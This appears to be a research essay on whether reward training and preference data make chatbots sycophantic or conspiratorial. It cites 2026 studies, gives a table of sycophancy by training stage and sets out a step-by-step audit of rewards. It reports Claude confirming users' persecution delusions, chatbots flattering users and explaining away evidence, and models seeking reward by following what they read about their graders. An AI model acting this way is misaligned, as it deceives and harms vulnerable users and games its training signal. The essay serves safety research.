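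In one group of these conversations, users thought someone was persecuting them. Over 30 to 50 exchanges or more, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof of coordinated plots by relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies, using phrases like "SMOKING GUN" and "100% certain". These responses fit several traits on the CONSPIR checklist, particularly the refusal to allow for accidents. No website could have described these personal plots in advance, so Claude can't have copied them from its training data.

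Most of the content probably came from the users. Claude rarely made up facts in the conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Far more often, it confirmed what the user already suspected, and the user then built on the confirmation. To protect privacy, the researchers relied on automated summaries instead of reading the conversations, and they warn that the summaries are not always accurate. The 0.076% also includes other distortions, such as telling users that they are prophets.

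Users gave these conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average. Developers who use such ratings as a reward, as OpenAI did in the withdrawn update, could therefore encourage the behaviour. But Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, the kind of reward model that Anthropic trains to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit answers from Claude that distort the user's beliefs or take over the user's decisions, then had the preference model pick the best of up to 32 answers. The share of bad answers changed little.

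This is the most relevant test of a reward so far. The bad answers had an advantage of about zero in the formula, so optimising for this reward would leave them about as common as before. But the conversations covered much more than conspiracies, and the automated grader was noisy.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who said a chatbot (mostly GPT-4o) had harmed them psychologically. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed at least one sign of sycophancy, and 37.5% told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. Chatbots sometimes explained away evidence against a user's beliefs, another trait on the checklist.

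The most common subjects were pseudoscience and conscious AI, each in about half of the logs. Three of the 19 users felt that someone was watching them, and one believed that OpenAI was committing genocide. The study has no comparison group, and its definition of sycophancy includes summarising what the user just said, which chatbots also do in ordinary conversations. The 70% figure is therefore not enough to conclude that sycophancy caused the delusions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes a possible mechanism, using a mathematical model in which a chatbot's agreement can mislead even a perfectly rational user.

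Rewards are only one explanation for these conversations. After forty messages about surveillance, a model is likely to continue the theme however it was trained. Researchers could check this by giving the same forty messages to a base model, the SFT model and the finished chatbot. If all three said the plot was real equally often, the rewards would explain little of the behaviour.

### Sycophancy without rewards

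Some models agree with users even before they are trained on human ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a long disagreement about this. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large pretrained models already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency. A later test on OpenAI's base models found little or no sycophancy.

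Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three tests on three open models at each stage of training. These are the percentages of sycophantic answers:

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference optimisation | Finished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
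| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shares the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Flatters or avoids challenging the user | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference optimisation raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. Most of the sycophancy was already present by the end of SFT, which is evidence that raters' preferences are not the only cause.

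It is weaker evidence against rewards in general. The biggest jump after SFT, from 81.8% to 93.5% for OLMo 3, came in a final stage of reinforcement learning that based its rewards on checking answers. Yang and colleagues also note that much of the SFT data was written by more advanced chatbots that had themselves been through preference training. As with the goblins, what looks like a plain set of examples may therefore reflect rewards from earlier training.

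*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that agreement with the user more than doubled in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model during preference optimisation. It offers a different explanation, which doesn't depend on raters who like agreement. In part of the preference data, one model wrote all the preferred answers and another wrote all the rejected ones. Training on that part alone made the model more sycophantic than training on the full data did, while the part in which GPT had judged the answers produced less than half of the full data's effect.

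The researchers then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The more sycophantic the writer of the preferred answers was relative to the other writer, the more sycophantic the model became. As with subliminal learning, a model might pick up a conspiratorial habit this way even if no rater favoured it.

Part of the disagreement comes from counting changed answers. Yao and colleagues point out that whether a model changes its answer depends on how much the user's claim shifts the log-odds and how far ahead the original answer was. Suppose a claim shifts the log-odds by 2 in both a base model and a chat model. If the original answer led by 1 in the base model and by 4 in the chat model, only the base model switches.

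They measured the effect of user pushback separately in 13 versions of open models. Every base model gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable person's. But when the user only objected, with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, and every post-trained model changed its answer more often than its base model did. Yang and colleagues found that base models gave up correct answers 59–78% of the time, but the users in their tests pushed back much harder, with arguments and citations. The two kinds of sycophancy could matter at different moments. Deference to a claim in the prompt, which pretraining seems to produce, would matter when a user asks a leading question like "Why did the CIA kill JFK?", while the tendency to give in to objections would matter when a believer keeps disputing a debunking.

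Post-training can also work against conspiracy theories. Developers train models to refuse some requests and correct false claims, and GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories that researchers had told it to promote. In the formula, such training gives conspiratorial answers a negative advantage, like the one that cuts a share from 1% to 0.14%. But if developers' examples mostly concern famous theories, the penalty may not carry over to a theory about the closure of a swimming pool, where a reward for lively or agreeable answers could still favour conspiratorial framing.

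### How to audit a reward for conspiratorial framing

A developer could find out directly whether its rewards favour the framing. The method below combines the scoring by Shapira and colleagues with OpenAI's tracking of goblins:

1. Collect a few hundred questions about famous theories, about new events like the pool closure, and about proven conspiracies like Volkswagen's.
2. For each question, write a plain, a conspiratorial and an angry answer with the same facts, like the contrast sets suggested for influence scores.
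3. Score every answer with each reward used in training, first separately and then combined with the weights used in training.
4. Subtract the plain answer's score from the conspiratorial one's, and divide by β to get the advantage.
5. Have the SFT model write its own answers to the same questions, and check whether best-of-*N* selection makes the framing more common.
6. During training, measure the share of conspiratorial answers at regular intervals, both with and without any system prompt to which a reward is tied.
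7. Train the model again with the suspect reward removed or corrected.

The angry version helps avoid mistaking a preference for lively tone for a preference for conspiracy. If the plain answer about the pool scores 1.2, the angry one 1.4 and the conspiratorial one 1.5, two-thirds of the conspiratorial answer's advantage over the plain one may be due to its tone. The Volkswagen questions are needed to detect a reward that penalises every accusation, which would look excellent on the pool but would also train the model to deny real cover-ups.

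Step 5 is necessary because researchers' answers may not resemble the model's own. It needs many samples. If the model uses the framing in 1% of its answers, only 28% of 32-answer sets will include it, so best-of-32 can't raise the framing's share above 28% even if answers that use it always get the highest reward.

Tracking in step 6 can show that the framing grows along with a reward and spreads to prompts where the reward doesn't apply, as the goblins did. Only the second training run in step 7 shows that the framing would have stayed rare without the reward.

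A model may also respond to what it has read about its graders, which an audit of scores can miss. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented articles. In one set, graders reward a certain coding style and the company's leaders want the opposite. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows how far the model follows the grader. In versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, this difference grew during reinforcement learning.

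The same method would work with articles claiming that graders reward dramatic explanations. If later versions of a model used more conspiratorial framing after training on such articles, the documents and the rewards would both be causes. The model would have learned what earns a reward from the documents, and learned to seek reward through reinforcement learning.

Outsiders can't run most of these steps on ChatGPT or Claude because the companies keep their reward models secret. They can do part of the work on OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose preference pairs are public. Yang and colleagues found that the preferred answers in these pairs activated a sycophancy direction more than the rejected ones did. Researchers could run the same comparison with a direction for conspiratorial framing.

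Simply counting how often the answer with the framing was preferred might also be enough. If 1% of answers in a set of 200,000 pairs used the framing, about 4,000 pairs would have it in exactly one answer. If the framing made no difference, that answer would be preferred about half the time, and 55% would be far too high for chance. The real number of useful pairs is probably much smaller, since many of the prompts concern mathematics or code. The researcher should also note which model wrote each answer, because differences in how the models write could produce the same imbalance.
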